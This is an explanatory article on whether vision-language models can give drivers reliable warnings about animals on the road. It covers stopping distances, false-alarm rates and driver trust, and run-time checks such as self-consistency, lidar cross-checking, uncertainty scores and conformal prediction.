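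Training on bad weather improved accuracy in snow. Yan and colleagues first trained a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on normal weather only. It answered the first question correctly 65% of the time in normal weather but 37% in snow. After further training on rain, sleet, snow and fog, it reached 63% in snow. Adding the lidar and radar maps to the camera image also raised the original model's average score on spatial questions from 44% to 49%.

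### From edited pictures to a real deer at night

Edited pictures keep the road, the objects and the question the same, so when Qwen3.5-9B loses 12.6 points, the added glare is almost certainly the cause. Real recordings can't isolate the cause this way, as the sleet result shows.

But an edited picture is useful only if it resembles the real condition. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) compared performance on edited and real pictures for networks that label every pixel in a road scene. Average performance over 15 kinds of edit had a correlation of 0.76 with performance in real bad conditions. The correlation was 0.87 for snow alone, but only 0.35 for fog. A high correlation means that the networks that do best on edited pictures also tend to do best on real ones, though the error rates may still differ.

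Distance may be one reason for the poor result with fog. Real fog removes more contrast the farther away an object is. If it leaves half of the contrast at 20 metres, it leaves only a sixteenth at 80 metres. The fog that Mammen and colleagues added varies in patches across the image but doesn't depend on distance, so it can't reproduce the way a distant deer fades before a near one.

The correlation was lowest for night, at 0.27, but this isn't a fair test of artificial darkness because Agnihotri and colleagues compared real night scenes with an edit called "brightness", which makes pictures lighter. DriveBench's "dark" edit is closer to night, since it darkens the picture and adds the kind of noise camera sensors produce in low light.

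Even a good edit of a daytime photo keeps the daytime lighting, with light coming from the sky and no bright patch on the road from the car's own headlights. Real dusk also causes several problems at once, such as noise and the motion blur of a longer exposure. Mammen and colleagues added one kind of damage at a time and didn't test darkness. Some differences could make a real deer easier to detect. For example, its eyes may reflect the headlights as two bright points, which wouldn't appear in a darkened daytime photo.

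## How accurate and how early must a warning be to help the driver?

A correct warning about a deer is of little use if the car is too close to slow down in time. It may also fail if the driver has heard so many false warnings that they no longer react.

### How much road a warning uses up

After hearing a warning, the driver needs time to react before the car starts to slow. If the car travels at speed v, the driver reacts in t seconds and the brakes slow the car at a rate a, the stopping distance is:

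d = vt + v² / 2a

At 90 km/h (25 metres per second), with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and hard braking at 7 m/s², this is 37.5 + 44.6, or about 82 metres. If the deer is 100 metres ahead, 18 metres remain, which the car covers in 0.7 seconds. The camera, detector, language model and speech synthesiser have to do all their work in that time. Each second they take uses up another 25 metres:

| Delay before the driver hears the warning | Speed on reaching the deer |
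|---|---|
| 0.7 seconds or less | The car stops in time |
| 1.0 second | 36 km/h |
| 1.5 seconds | 60 km/h |
| 2.0 seconds | 76 km/h |
| 2.5 seconds | 90 km/h |

A slightly late warning still helps because the driver can slow down before impact, and a car at 36 km/h has 84% less kinetic energy than one at 90 km/h. But the 2025 Brazilian prototype took at least 1.9 seconds to reply when it used an image, and with a 1.9-second delay the car would reach the deer at 73 km/h. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², stopping takes 116 metres, so even an instant warning would come too late for the car to stop before reaching the deer.

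Long sentences add to the delay. *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* gives the normal rate of English speech as 150 to 160 words a minute. At that rate, "Deer on the right, slow down" takes about 2.3 seconds. The driver can start braking before the sentence ends, so the most useful word should come first. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, recommends a single word or a short phrase with as few syllables as possible. The asynchrony study used "Left", "Right" and "Look".

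*Influences of Vehicle Communication on Human Driving Reactions* cites an experiment in which warnings 5 to 8 seconds before a collision improved safety most. The 30 participants each went through 16 collision scenarios in a city. At 90 km/h, that timing means warning about a deer 125 to 200 metres away. The deer would be only 12 to 20 pixels wide in the 1,920-pixel camera image described earlier, so the system would have to identify it at distances where errors are most likely. An early warning also gives the deer more time to walk back into the forest before the car arrives, which can make a correct warning look false.

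Current prototypes often give less time than this. Sapundzhi reviewed 113 simulated and recorded events by hand, and the collision warning system detected 68 of them at least 1.5 seconds before the point of conflict. At 90 km/h, a driver with 1.5 seconds left would reach the deer before braking.

### Why most warnings about rare animals are false

Suppose the system checks the road once a second and a real animal appears in one check per 1,000 hours of driving. That is one check in 3.6 million. The share of warnings that are true is:

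precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

Suppose a system checks the road once a second, and an animal appears in one check per 1,000 hours of driving. If the system detects 95% of animals and gives a false alarm in 0.1% of checks without one, it gives 3.6 false alarms an hour. Over 1,000 hours, the driver hears about 3,600 false warnings and, on average, 0.95 true ones, so only about 0.03% of warnings are true.

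| False-alarm rate per check | Time between false alarms | Share of warnings that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 17 minutes | 0.03% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 28 hours | 2.6% |
| 1 in 3.8 million | 1,050 hours | 50% |
| 1 in 34 million | 9,500 hours | 90% |

Better recall barely changes these figures. Even a system that found every animal would have a precision of about 0.03% at the first rate.

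The best-balanced wildlife-camera model in *Standing on Open Shoulders* reported an animal in 7.4% of empty images. At one check a second, that would be 266 false alarms an hour. Wildlife cameras and car cameras produce different images, but 7.4% is about 280,000 times as high as one in 3.8 million. The lower rate is also hard to prove by test driving.

The rates in the table are illustrative, and precision depends heavily on how common animals are. If the system ran only on forest roads at dusk, and an animal appeared every 10 hours instead of every 1,000, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 would give a precision of 2.6%. Cutting false alarms a hundredfold would improve precision by the same amount.

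Errors in successive frames are also correlated, because a bush that looks like a deer in one frame will probably look like one in the next. If each mistake lasts five checks and the software combines them into one warning, the driver hears 0.7 false warnings an hour instead of 3.6. But this correlation also makes mistakes harder to filter out. Requiring two detections in a row would cut the error rate from one in 1,000 to one in a million if errors were independent, but only to one in 2,000 if half of them recur at the next check.

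A real deer usually stays in view for several checks, so the system has several chances to detect it. An engineer therefore needs to count results per animal and per separate warning, as well as per frame.

### What false alarms do to drivers

Volvo's head of safety estimated that drivers lose trust when about half of the warnings are senseless. Experiments suggest that this threshold depends on the kind of false alarm and how many the driver has heard.

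In *Cooperative warning systems*, Naujoks, Kiesel and Neukum (2016) tested 80 people in a driving simulator. On city streets, parked cars or traffic hid a pedestrian, cyclist or vehicle that was about to cross the driver's path. Each driver met 12 such conflicts in about 45 minutes. Drivers in some groups also received eight wrong alarms, so only 60% of their warnings were correct.

The wrong alarms came in two kinds. A "false" alarm had no visible cause. An "unnecessary" alarm had one, such as a pedestrian standing at the kerb who never stepped into the road. All the warnings appeared as a picture on a head-up display, and half of the warned drivers also heard a tone. The researchers counted a conflict as critical if the car came within one second of reaching the other road user:

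| Warnings | Critical conflicts, picture and tone | Critical conflicts, picture only |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 12% | 6% |
| 40% false | 19% | 9% |
| 40% unnecessary | 1% | 16% |

Drivers without warnings had critical conflicts 78% of the time, so even the unreliable system helped a lot. Drivers who received false alarms with a tone still braked 0.93 seconds earlier than unassisted drivers, compared with 1.06 seconds for those whose warnings were all correct. At 90 km/h, all-correct warnings would lead drivers to brake about 27 metres sooner, and false alarms would reduce that distance by about 3 metres.

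With the tone, the increase from 12% to 19% was statistically significant. The paper gives an odds ratio of 4.38 for this increase, but the raw counts give about 1.8. The larger figure probably applies only to the one traffic situation, out of four, that the statistical model used as its reference. Without the tone, the differences between the groups could be due to chance.

This suggests that drivers will forgive a deer warning much more readily if it was triggered by a deer grazing behind a fence than by a bush. A driver who hears "horse" and sees a deer can also easily tell what caused the warning. At dusk, though, the car may detect a deer that the driver never sees, so the driver will think the warning was false.

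The simulator drivers had good reason to keep heeding the warnings, because they met a real hazard about every four minutes and couldn't see it without help. Someone who goes months between encounters with deer doesn't get such frequent evidence that the warnings are useful.

The first warning may be especially important. In *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts*, Weibull, Norell and colleagues (2026) had 80 people drive on a simulated motorway and told them three times to make way for an emergency vehicle. One warning was false, the first for half of the drivers and the second for the other half.

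At the first true warning, drivers who had already received a false one delayed the emergency vehicle by 8.45 seconds on average, compared with 1.58 seconds for those who had not. The effect was large, explaining a fifth of the variation that the other factors did not (partial eta squared = 0.20). By the last warning, when every driver had received one false and one earlier true warning, the two groups' averages were 3.95 and 3.6 seconds. One true warning therefore seems to undo much of the effect of a false one, but if a driver encounters one animal per 1,000 hours of driving, a true warning could take years to come.

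The warning came 18 seconds before the emergency vehicle passed, so drivers had time to look for it and decide whether to move, and these delays are not braking times. *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles* (Weibull, Lidestam and Prytz, 2023), an earlier study with 110 drivers, also found that false alarms made drivers worse at moving over, but it was too small to test whether the order of the false alarms mattered.

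Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, found that false alarms could eliminate the benefit of a warning. In their first experiment, 46 young drivers watched short dashcam clips, each containing a hazard, and pressed a key to show which side the hazard was on. Three quick beeps helped, and earlier beeps helped more. People responded 0.08 seconds after the hazard began when the beeps came half a second before it, compared with 0.29 seconds when the beeps and the hazard began together.

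In the second experiment, with 48 other drivers, only half of the clips contained a hazard, and some beeps were false alarms. The beeps no longer helped people detect hazards faster, even in the group with 80% valid trials. The response times favoured "no effect" over "some effect" by about 12 to 1.

This seems to contradict the simulator study by Naujoks and colleagues, in which drivers benefited from warnings that were only 60% correct, but the tasks were very different. Participants in Song and Wolfe's dashcam study were already watching for hazards and located 93% of them correctly, so a beep could not help much. Naujoks and colleagues hid the hazards. Song and Wolfe also gave each person at least 20 false alarms, compared with eight in the simulator study. A warning about a deer that the driver hasn't seen is closer to the simulator study, but months of false alarms are closer to the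 dashcam study.

Naujoks and colleagues cite a 2007 review by Wickens and Dixon, which concluded that warnings don't help if their reliability is below about 70%, plus or minus roughly 14 points. The 60% result from Naujoks and colleagues is within that margin. All these figures are far above the example's precision of 0.03%. Even so, Song and Wolfe cite studies of police records in which ordinary forward collision warnings reduced crashes, although only a small share of these warnings come before a real near-collision. Many of the others probably have a visible cause, such as a car braking ahead.

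Too much trust is dangerous as well. *Dynamics of Drivers' Trust in Warning Systems* (Abe, Itoh and Tanaka, 2002) found that false alarms reduced trust and slowed braking, but drivers who trusted the system too much were also slow to recognise a hazard when no alarm came. When a system almost never errs, each miss may therefore be more dangerous.

Matching a warning's urgency to the system's confidence can limit the harm from false alarms. Naujoks and colleagues cite earlier studies in which graded warnings reduced the effect of false alarms, and Sony's three levels of prompt are based on a similar idea. This only works if the system's confidence is reliable, and it often isn't in glare or darkness.

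### Speech or a tone?

Spoken warnings have an advantage over visual ones because the driver doesn't have to look away from the road. In the 2026 emergency-vehicle study, drivers who heard the warning caused an average delay of 3.37 seconds, compared with 5.41 seconds for those who saw the same words on the instrument panel. The effect of warning format (partial eta squared = 0.08) was smaller than that of the false alarm.

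Evidence is mixed on whether spoken warnings work better than tones. According to *A Comparison of Different Informative Vibrotactile Forward Collision Warnings*, drivers brake sooner after meaningful signals, such as the word "danger" or a car horn, than after pure tones, but they may also brake more often for false alarms. *Driving-Simulator-Based Test on the Effectiveness of Auditory Red-Light Running Vehicle Warning System* cites an experiment by Chang and colleagues on warnings about vehicles running a red light, in which drivers crashed in 16% of cases with a beep and 26% with a spoken message.

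*Multimodal Warnings Design for In-Vehicle Robots under Driving Safety Scenarios* cites work by Forster and colleagues in which people rated speech higher than generic sounds for trust, usability and acceptance. But these higher ratings don't necessarily mean that spoken warnings are more accurate or faster.

A car could combine a detector with a language model by playing a tone as soon as the detector finds something large near the road, then adding "deer, right" when the language model has identified the animal. The driver would start reacting to the tone, so the language model's delay would matter less. But the language model couldn't stop a false alarm that had already sounded.

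### Which errors change what the driver does

For most drivers, it makes no difference if a warning misidentifies a deer as a horse. Teaching a model to distinguish red deer from fallow deer would therefore make it more accurate without making its warnings more useful.

Misidentifying an object matters if it changes how hard the driver brakes. A driver who is told that a deer is a bird or a plastic bag may barely slow down, while mistaking a bird for a deer may lead the driver to brake hard in front of a lorry. Confusing one large animal with another can sometimes matter too, since a horse may have a rider who needs extra room.

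Overestimating the distance to an animal can make the warning late. The deer on a bank in the earlier example appeared 1.4 times as far away as it was. If the software warns only when the estimated distance falls to 100 metres, the deer is really 71 metres away, less than the 82 metres the car needs to stop. Even with no further delay, the car would still be travelling at 44 km/h when it reached the deer.

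Naming the wrong side of the road is probably worse than naming the wrong species, since the driver may look left, or even steer right, while the deer comes from the right. Song and Wolfe describe an earlier experiment in which visual cues to a hazard's location were correct only half the time. Correct cues made people faster, but wrong ones drastically reduced their accuracy. If the system is unsure of the side, "animal ahead" is safer than guessing which side.

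A missed hazard may be the worst error for a driver who relies on the system, though it leaves other drivers no worse off than they would be without it. A single false alarm on an empty road does little harm, but the harm grows with the traffic behind the car and the number of false alarms the driver has already heard.

These costs determine how sure the system should be before it warns. If a missed deer costs M and a false alarm costs F, a warning is worthwhile when the probability of a deer is above:

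F / (F + M)

If a miss is 50 times as harmful as a false alarm, the system should warn at any probability above 2%. At the precision of 0.03% in the first example, a miss would have to be about 3,800 times as harmful to justify a warning. The formula underestimates F because it treats each warning separately and leaves out the true warnings that a driver annoyed by false alarms will later ignore.

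### A model that can wait before it warns

VLAlert, the system in *Observe Before You Alert*, tries to reduce false alarms by gathering more evidence when the scene is unclear. It receives eight video frames once a second. A small vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-4B, describes the danger in each frame, and two other networks use its internal activations to choose between "silent", "observe" and "alert".

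The system's choice of "silent", "observe" or "alert" affects which frames it examines next. After "silent", it takes frames spread over a long period for context. After "alert", it takes closely spaced recent frames to follow fast movement, and after "observe", it takes a mixture of both. It can go directly from "silent" to "alert" only if the probability of "alert" is above 60%. The driver gets a warning only after two "alert" choices in a row, and the system then waits at least three seconds before giving another.

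This caution delays the warning, because the two choices are a second apart and each takes about 0.18 seconds to compute on a powerful desktop graphics card. If a deer suddenly came into view 100 metres ahead, the warning would start at least 1.2 seconds later, but the driver would need it within 0.7 seconds to come to a full stop in time.

The researchers measured performance on 1,219 dashcam videos, 794 of which contained a dangerous event. They combined four results into a Driver-Aware Utility Score (DAUS):

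DAUS = (M × R × P × U)^(1/4)

M measures how well the system ranks dangerous moments above safe ones at different times before the event. R is the share of dangerous videos in which the system gives an alert, and P is the precision for each one-second time step. U is the average warning time divided by the intended warning time, capped at 1. The formula multiplies the four, so a system that scores zero on any one of them scores zero overall.

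VLAlert scored 0.488, and the best rival, Open-BADAS, scored 0.475. VLAlert covered 88% of the dangerous videos, but its precision per time step was only 19%. With M at 0.503, these figures imply a U of about 0.68, or an average warning time of 3.4 seconds if the intended time is 5 seconds. A car at 90 km/h travels 85 metres in that time, barely more than its stopping distance. The fourth root also reduces the penalty for false alarms, since halving the precision would lower the score by only 16%.

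Precision is measured over time steps, and several steps can belong to one warning, so a precision of 19% doesn't mean that 81% of the warnings a driver heard would be false. A step counts as correct only if it falls in the last five seconds before the event, so an alert six seconds before a crash counts as an error even though the driver might welcome it.

But the figure could also be far too optimistic for ordinary roads, because the test videos contain so much danger. The published F1 score of 0.297 makes it possible to work out the recall per time step:

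recall = F1 × P / (2P − F1) = 0.297 × 0.188 / (0.376 − 0.297) ≈ 0.71

VLAlert's balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of dangerous and safe steps that it classified correctly, was 0.648. This means that it wrongly flagged about 41% of the safe steps. About 12% of all steps were dangerous. If one in 1,000 were dangerous and the error rates stayed the same, only 0.2% of flagged steps would be dangerous, and the system would flag nearly 25 minutes of every hour. It may flag a smaller share of safe steps in ordinary driving than in these clips, but the paper doesn't measure how often it would warn on uneventful journeys.

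Frequent alerts also make high coverage easier to achieve. A system that flagged 45% of seconds at random would flag at least one second in 95% of five-second periods. VLAlert tells danger from safety with an AUROC of 0.69, which is better than the 0.5 expected by chance. The "observe" option contributes only a little to this. In a separate comparison, merging it with "silent" lowered AUROC from 0.73 to 0.71 and hardly changed F1.

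VLAlert was also tested on 221 real clips in which a driver took over from a driver-assistance system for safety reasons. It alerted during the last five seconds before the takeover in 88.7% of the clips, compared with 74.2% for Open-BADAS. This is good evidence that VLAlert responds to situations that worry drivers, but every clip contained a takeover, so the test can't measure how often VLAlert would warn drivers unnecessarily.

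### Do explanations help people predict a car's mistakes?

A driver who understands why a system errs may know when to rely on it. In a study published in Nature in September 2026, researchers at MIT and the self-driving car company Motional tested this idea with a program called CW-Net. CW-Net, which is not a language model, chooses from a fixed list of concepts, such as "close to cyclist", according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*.

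The researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million labelled examples of driving scenes and inserted it into the middle of the network that plans the car's path. The last part of that network has to use the concepts to choose the path, so the concepts on the display influence what the car does. A language model that explains the decision afterwards may give a plausible reason that had no effect on it.

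*Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) describes a test in which the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone. The safety driver blamed the cone, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed it. CW-Net, which explains the car's behaviour, displayed "approaching stopped vehicle", although no vehicle was there. The message correctly explained why the car stopped, but it would have failed as a driver warning, which must describe the road accurately.

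In another test, the car stopped for a cyclist, and the safety driver assumed that the planning network had taken the cyclist into account. CW-Net showed that it hadn't; a separate emergency system had applied the brakes. After learning this, the driver was more careful around the cyclist.

The researchers also ran larger online studies, in which non-experts saw simulations of real driving situations from Las Vegas. According to MIT News, CW-Net's explanations made them significantly better at predicting what the car would do. The cone test shows that people can learn something useful about a car's mistakes even from an explanation that is wrong about the scene.

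The participants were judging how an automated car would behave, not deciding whether to brake for a deer. With 0.7 seconds to spare, a driver has no time to study an explanation. One could help more after a false alarm, by telling the driver that the system mistook a bush for a deer and that this often happens at dusk.

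## Can the car catch a wrong warning before the driver hears it?

A run-time check tests the system's output while the car is driving. It can block a doubtful warning, make it vaguer or let it through. If the deer is 100 metres ahead, the whole system, including the check, must finish within 0.7 seconds for the car to stop in time.

### Asking the model again

A model that picks its words partly at random may answer the same question differently each time. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) used these differences to find invented facts in text written by GPT-3. The method is based on the idea that a model tends to repeat what it has learned well, while the facts it invents vary from one answer to the next.

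In one version, the model writes a main answer and then answers the same question 20 more times at a temperature of 1. A language model then compares each sentence of the main answer with each of the other answers and replies "yes" or "no" to whether that answer supports the sentence. The inconsistency score is the average over all N comparisons:

S = (1/N) × Σₙ xₙ

Here xₙ is 0 for "yes" and 1 for "no". Suppose a VLM first answers "horse on the right", and four more runs give "deer", "deer", "horse" and "deer". The score is 0.75, so the software holds the warning back. But if a bush looks so much like a deer that all five runs give "deer", the score is 0 and the false alarm goes through. The same may happen in poor light, where Xie and colleagues found that VLMs often answer from general knowledge.

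The check can't catch a hazard the model doesn't mention, because there is no sentence to test. Mahawatta Dona's *Evaluating and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in Perception Tasks* found that a vote among three answers helped little with models that often missed pedestrians, but adding information from earlier frames did help.

### Self-checks on road images

Mahawatta Dona, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can Check Their Own Results to Mitigate Hallucinations*, adapted the method to 1,840 road images from the United States and Sweden. When Llama 3 checked LLaVA's descriptions, it flagged almost none of those that contained an invented road user. Its F1 score was still 92%, because it approved nearly everything and most of the descriptions were right. GPT-4o flagged 30% of the faulty descriptions, but also 20% of the good ones.

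In a later study, Mahawatta Dona, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2025), in *BetterCheck*, had models check their own descriptions of 500 images. Each model described an image three times and then compared every sentence with the other two descriptions. People had already marked the sentences as right or wrong:

| Model | Wrong sentences let through | Right sentences rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59% | 9% |
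| LLaVA | 75% | 11% |

(The figures for a third model, MiniCPM-V, are identical to those for a different comparison in the same paper, so they are probably a copying error.)

When nearly all sentences are correct, a check that rejects 9% of the correct ones removes far more correct sentences than wrong ones. People judged 99.6% of GPT-4o's sentences correct, so about four in 1,000 were wrong. At the rates in the table, the check would remove one or two of those four, along with about 85 correct sentences.

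The trial published by Mahawatta Dona and colleagues in 2026 had the opposite problem. LLaVA listed the road users in each of 1,000 nuScenes images five times, and GPT-4o compared the first list with each of the other four. The first list passed if its average consistency was above 0.5, so at least three of the other four had to support it.

| LLaVA's first answer | Passed | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
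| Correct (690) | 57 | 633 |
| Wrong (310) | 5 | 305 |

The check stopped 98% of the wrong answers, but also 92% of the correct ones. A second run gave almost the same result. If a warning system treated real deer this way, the driver would hear about only one in twelve of those that the model had correctly reported. (The paper's text describes the five wrong answers as ones that the check caught, but its specificity of 98.4% is 305 / 310, so the check must have let them through.)

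The check may have been so strict because it compared whole lists. Suppose each object has an 80% chance of appearing again in another answer. A single object would then appear in at least three of four other answers 82% of the time. If all five objects on a list had to reappear together in at least three of the four, the list would pass only 11% of the time. A driver warning usually names one object, so the check might reject correct warnings less often than correct lists.

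### How 690 answers could be correct

The paper's definition of a correct answer must differ from its definition of a perfect list, because there were 690 correct answers but only 78 of LLaVA's 1,000 lists (7.8%) were perfect. A perfect list has to include every object the right number of times.

For the self-check, the paper uses the looser measures from the 2024 study. A description counted as correct if it invented no road user or, in a separate analysis, if it overlooked none. Only the kinds of road user had to match, not the number, so "There are cars" was correct for two cars or ten. LLaVA met each condition in 76% to 77% of cases, not far from the 69% in the 2026 trial.

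The 2026 paper doesn't state which definition it used, so this explanation is likely but not certain. If "correct" meant only that an answer contained no invented details, some of the 690 answers may have left out a pedestrian.

With an average response time of six seconds, this version is too slow for urgent warnings. A car at 90 km/h travels 150 metres in that time, so it would already have passed the deer. Software can request the five answers at the same time, but it can't compare them until they arrive. *BetterCheck* also concluded that the models it tested were unsuitable for driver assistance, because they needed too much computing power or the round trip to the cloud took too long.

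### Comparing the warning with another sensor

A second sensor can check whether an object is present where the VLM reports a deer. As *Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts* notes, VLMs don't naturally accept lidar data, so separate software usually has to make the comparison.

Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues (2021), in *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving*, describe such a check. Their software divides the area around the car into a grid and uses lidar points to estimate the probability that each cell is occupied, P. It ignores points from the ground and from things the car can pass under. It then compares the grid with the list of reported objects:

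invented object: the highest P inside the object's area is below τ₁

missed object: P is above τ₂ in a cell outside every reported object's area

Engineers set the thresholds τ₁ and τ₂, and each object's area includes a safety margin for measurement noise. If the VLM reports a deer where the grid is empty, the software can block the warning. If the deer is 100 metres away but the camera software places it at 140 metres, both tests fail, because the grid is empty at the reported position and the software has placed no object at the real one. The tests can catch this error only if the lidar reaches that far, which the one in nuScenes doesn't.

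Errors that make an object seem too close are harder for this method to detect. Buerkle and colleagues accept this because they expect the car to drive more cautiously. In a warning system, though, such an error could cause an unnecessary alarm.

Other sensors would catch different mistakes:

| Second sensor | Errors it can catch | Errors it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar | A deer reported on an empty road, or at too great a distance | A bush called a deer; a deer called a horse |
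| Radar | A wrong distance or speed | A signpost called a deer; a deer called a horse |
| Thermal camera | A cold bush, or a deer on a road sign, reported as a live deer | A deer called a horse |

None of the car's checks can reliably correct a misidentified species. A second sensor may also fail to confirm a real deer, for example when radar software discards the echo because the animal is standing still.

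Buerkle and colleagues also check whether an object's movement is physically possible. The software predicts the object's next position from its speed and heading. It raises an error if the measured position is too far from the prediction, or if the object appears to accelerate, brake or turn impossibly fast. A kangaroo whose measured distance suddenly drops from 100 metres to 50 metres when it lands would fail this test.

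These calculations are light enough to run on simple computers, so the main delay is waiting for new sensor data. A lidar that scans ten times a second would add a delay of at most 0.1 seconds, in which a car at 90 km/h travels 2.5 metres.

The missed-object test can also detect obstacles of any class. It would respond to a deer even if the detector had no class for deer, and its result wouldn't change if the label switched between "horse" and "cow". But roadside trees, fences and bushes also occupy cells, and an alarm for all of them would sound almost constantly. Engineers would have to limit the test to the car's path, so the test would respond to a deer only when it stepped onto the road.

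Engineers also have to decide whether to warn the driver when the sensors disagree. Suppose the camera system finds 90% of deer and the lidar software finds 80%, and their errors are independent. A car that warns only when both detect a deer would catch 72% of deer, and one that warns when either does would catch 98%. If each system also gives a false alarm in one check per 1,000, requiring both to agree cuts the rate to one in a million, while accepting either raises it to about one in 500.

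### Conflicting evidence and unfamiliar pictures

Other checks use the VLM's internal values, so the software doesn't have to ask again. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification*, do this at the model's last layer, which turns internal features into raw scores for the next word. They treat each feature as evidence for or against each possible word, add up the two kinds, and convert each total into a degree of belief:

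belief for = 1 − e^(−w⁺)

belief against = 1 − e^(−w⁻)

Here w⁺ is the total evidence for a word and w⁻ is the total evidence against it. If both are 2 for "deer", the beliefs for and against the word are both 86%, so the evidence conflicts. If both are 0.1, both beliefs are 10%, so the model has little information either way, which Huang and colleagues call ignorance. The full method combines these values over all possible words and averages the result over the answer.

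Huang and colleagues compared this with other methods on four VLMs. The AUROC here shows how well each uncertainty score separates wrong answers from right ones, and the times are for one of the models, InternVL2.5-8B:

| Method | Extra time | AUROC, hallucinations | AUROC, unfamiliar pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing ten answers | 0.89 s | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Word probabilities | 3 millionths of a second | 0.74 | 0.67 |
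| Conflict | 0.0009 s | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Ignorance | 0.0045 s | 0.66 | 0.95 |

At 90 km/h, a car travels 22 metres while the software compares ten answers, but only 2 centimetres while it calculates conflict. These distances are based on processing times from a data-centre graphics card, and a car's computer would probably be slower.

Conflict was barely better than word probabilities at detecting hallucinations, and for InternVL it was worse (0.61 against 0.76). The gain was larger on unfamiliar pictures, whose style or quality differs from the training data. A car could use a high ignorance score to recognise that its camera image is unlike anything the model was trained on. But two of the four models had an ignorance AUROC of 0.999 on these pictures, which is surprisingly high for a difficult test, so engineers would need to repeat the test on road scenes.

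The method needs access to the model's internal features. A carmaker could use it with a model that runs on the car's own computer, but not with a cloud service that only accepts and returns text.

Simply letting the model decline to answer works poorly. When the researchers added "None of the above" to the choices and told two of the models to pick it if unsure, those models chose it less than 5% of the time.

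### When the answer is "deer or horse"

Conformal prediction outputs a set of possible names instead of only the most likely one. The engineer chooses how often the set must contain the correct name, for example 90% of the time.

The engineer first runs the model on labelled pictures that it didn't train on, and records the score it gives to the correct name in each. With n pictures and an accepted error rate of α, the threshold is the k-th lowest of these scores, where:

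k = α(n + 1), rounded down

With 19 pictures and an error rate of 10%, k is 2, so the threshold is the second-lowest score for the correct name. If the two lowest scores were 0.21 and 0.30, the threshold is 0.30. In a new picture, the correct name's score is equally likely to fall in any of the 20 positions below, between or above the 19 recorded scores. Only two of these positions are below the threshold, so the set leaves out the correct name at most 10% of the time.

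Suppose the system now gives the deer these invented scores:

| Possible answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Horse | 0.46 |
| Deer | 0.41 |
| Fallen branch | 0.06 |
| Dog | 0.04 |
| Nothing there | 0.03 |

Only "horse" and "deer" reach the threshold, so the answer is "deer or horse". A system that used only the top name would have output "horse". Comparing five numbers with a threshold adds negligible time.

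The 90% guarantee applies only if the new pictures come from the same mix of conditions as the labelled ones. If the engineer used only daytime pictures, it doesn't hold at dusk. Even when the mix matches, the 90% is an average across all conditions. If 90% of the pictures are from daytime and the other 10% are from dusk, the sets could contain the right name 94% of the time in daytime but only 54% of the time at dusk, and the overall rate would still be 90%. The sets also can't include "deer" if it isn't on the list of possible answers.

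### Less detail, fewer wrong words

A driver has no use for "deer or horse" as a spoken warning, but the software can choose the most specific phrase that covers both. If the scores above were accurate probabilities, the options would be:

| Warning | True if the object is a | Chance of being true |
|---|---|---|
| "Horse ahead" | Horse | 46% |
| "Large animal ahead" | Horse or deer | 87% |
| "Animal ahead" | Horse, deer or dog | 91% |
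| "Obstacle ahead" | Horse, deer, dog or branch | 97% |

"Large animal ahead" nearly doubles the chance that the warning is right, and the driver loses almost no useful information. "Obstacle ahead" adds another ten percentage points but omits that the hazard may suddenly move. Neither phrase prevents a false alarm when nothing is there.

Using a vague word to describe something the system has found is different from using one to search for hazards. Greer, Keskar and colleagues (2026), in *Vision and Language*, tested the second use with CLIP, the image-text matching model that Richards also studied. They compared dashcam frames with phrases about animals, with phrases about hazards in general, and with phrases such as "normal driving scene". The scores below show how closely the system's timing matched the human labels, with 1 as a perfect match:

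| Search phrases | Match during hazards | Match during normal driving |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| Hazards in general | 0.59 | 0.56 |

The general phrases covered slightly more of the hazards but did much worse in normal driving. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers tuned the animal threshold only on animal videos and the general one on all hazard videos. Unexpectedly, replacing "road work ahead" with "construction zone" and changing the phrase for a normal road together cut the overall score for roadworks by 46%.

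A cautious design would therefore search for specific hazards but describe them in vaguer words when the system is unsure.

### Why checks fail together

Adding a second check helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose each of two checks misses a share p of the wrong warnings, and their mistakes have a correlation of ρ. The share that gets past both is:

p² + ρp(1 − p)

If each check misses 10%, independent checks would together miss 1%. With a correlation of 0.5, they would miss 5.5%.

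Correlations of this size occur between real models. Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, compared 17 VLMs from eight families on general picture questions. The correlation between models' results was 0.67 within a family and 0.53 between families. Bugaud gives a formula for how many independent voters n correlated models are worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

By this formula, five models from one family count as about 1.4 independent models. On one set of 20,001 questions, Bugaud estimated that all 17 models together counted as fewer than three independent ones. On 2.5% of these questions, the best model overall was right but the majority outvoted it. Giving each family one vote recovered about a quarter of these correct answers.

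Models also tend to be wrong for similar reasons. When two VLMs both failed a question in *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026), they failed for the same reason 71% to 76% of the time. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) describes cases where three independently trained VLMs confidently gave the same wrong answer without using the relevant part of the image.

Checks can also share an input. Low sun may affect the detector, the VLM and every repeated answer, because they all use the same camera. The evidence and conformal checks depend on values that the VLM calculated from that image. Darkness affects lidar much less than cameras, but thick fog can weaken both. Lidar and camera checks also share an error if both use the same wrong clock or faulty estimate of the car's position.

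### Should the language model control urgent warnings?

Because these checks take time and can share errors, there is reason to keep urgent warnings and braking in a separate channel. Buerkle and colleagues describe a common design for automated cars in which a main channel does the complex work and a simpler safety channel monitors it. In a warning system, conventional software using radar, lidar and a detector could control the urgent tone and the brakes, and the VLM would only add details.

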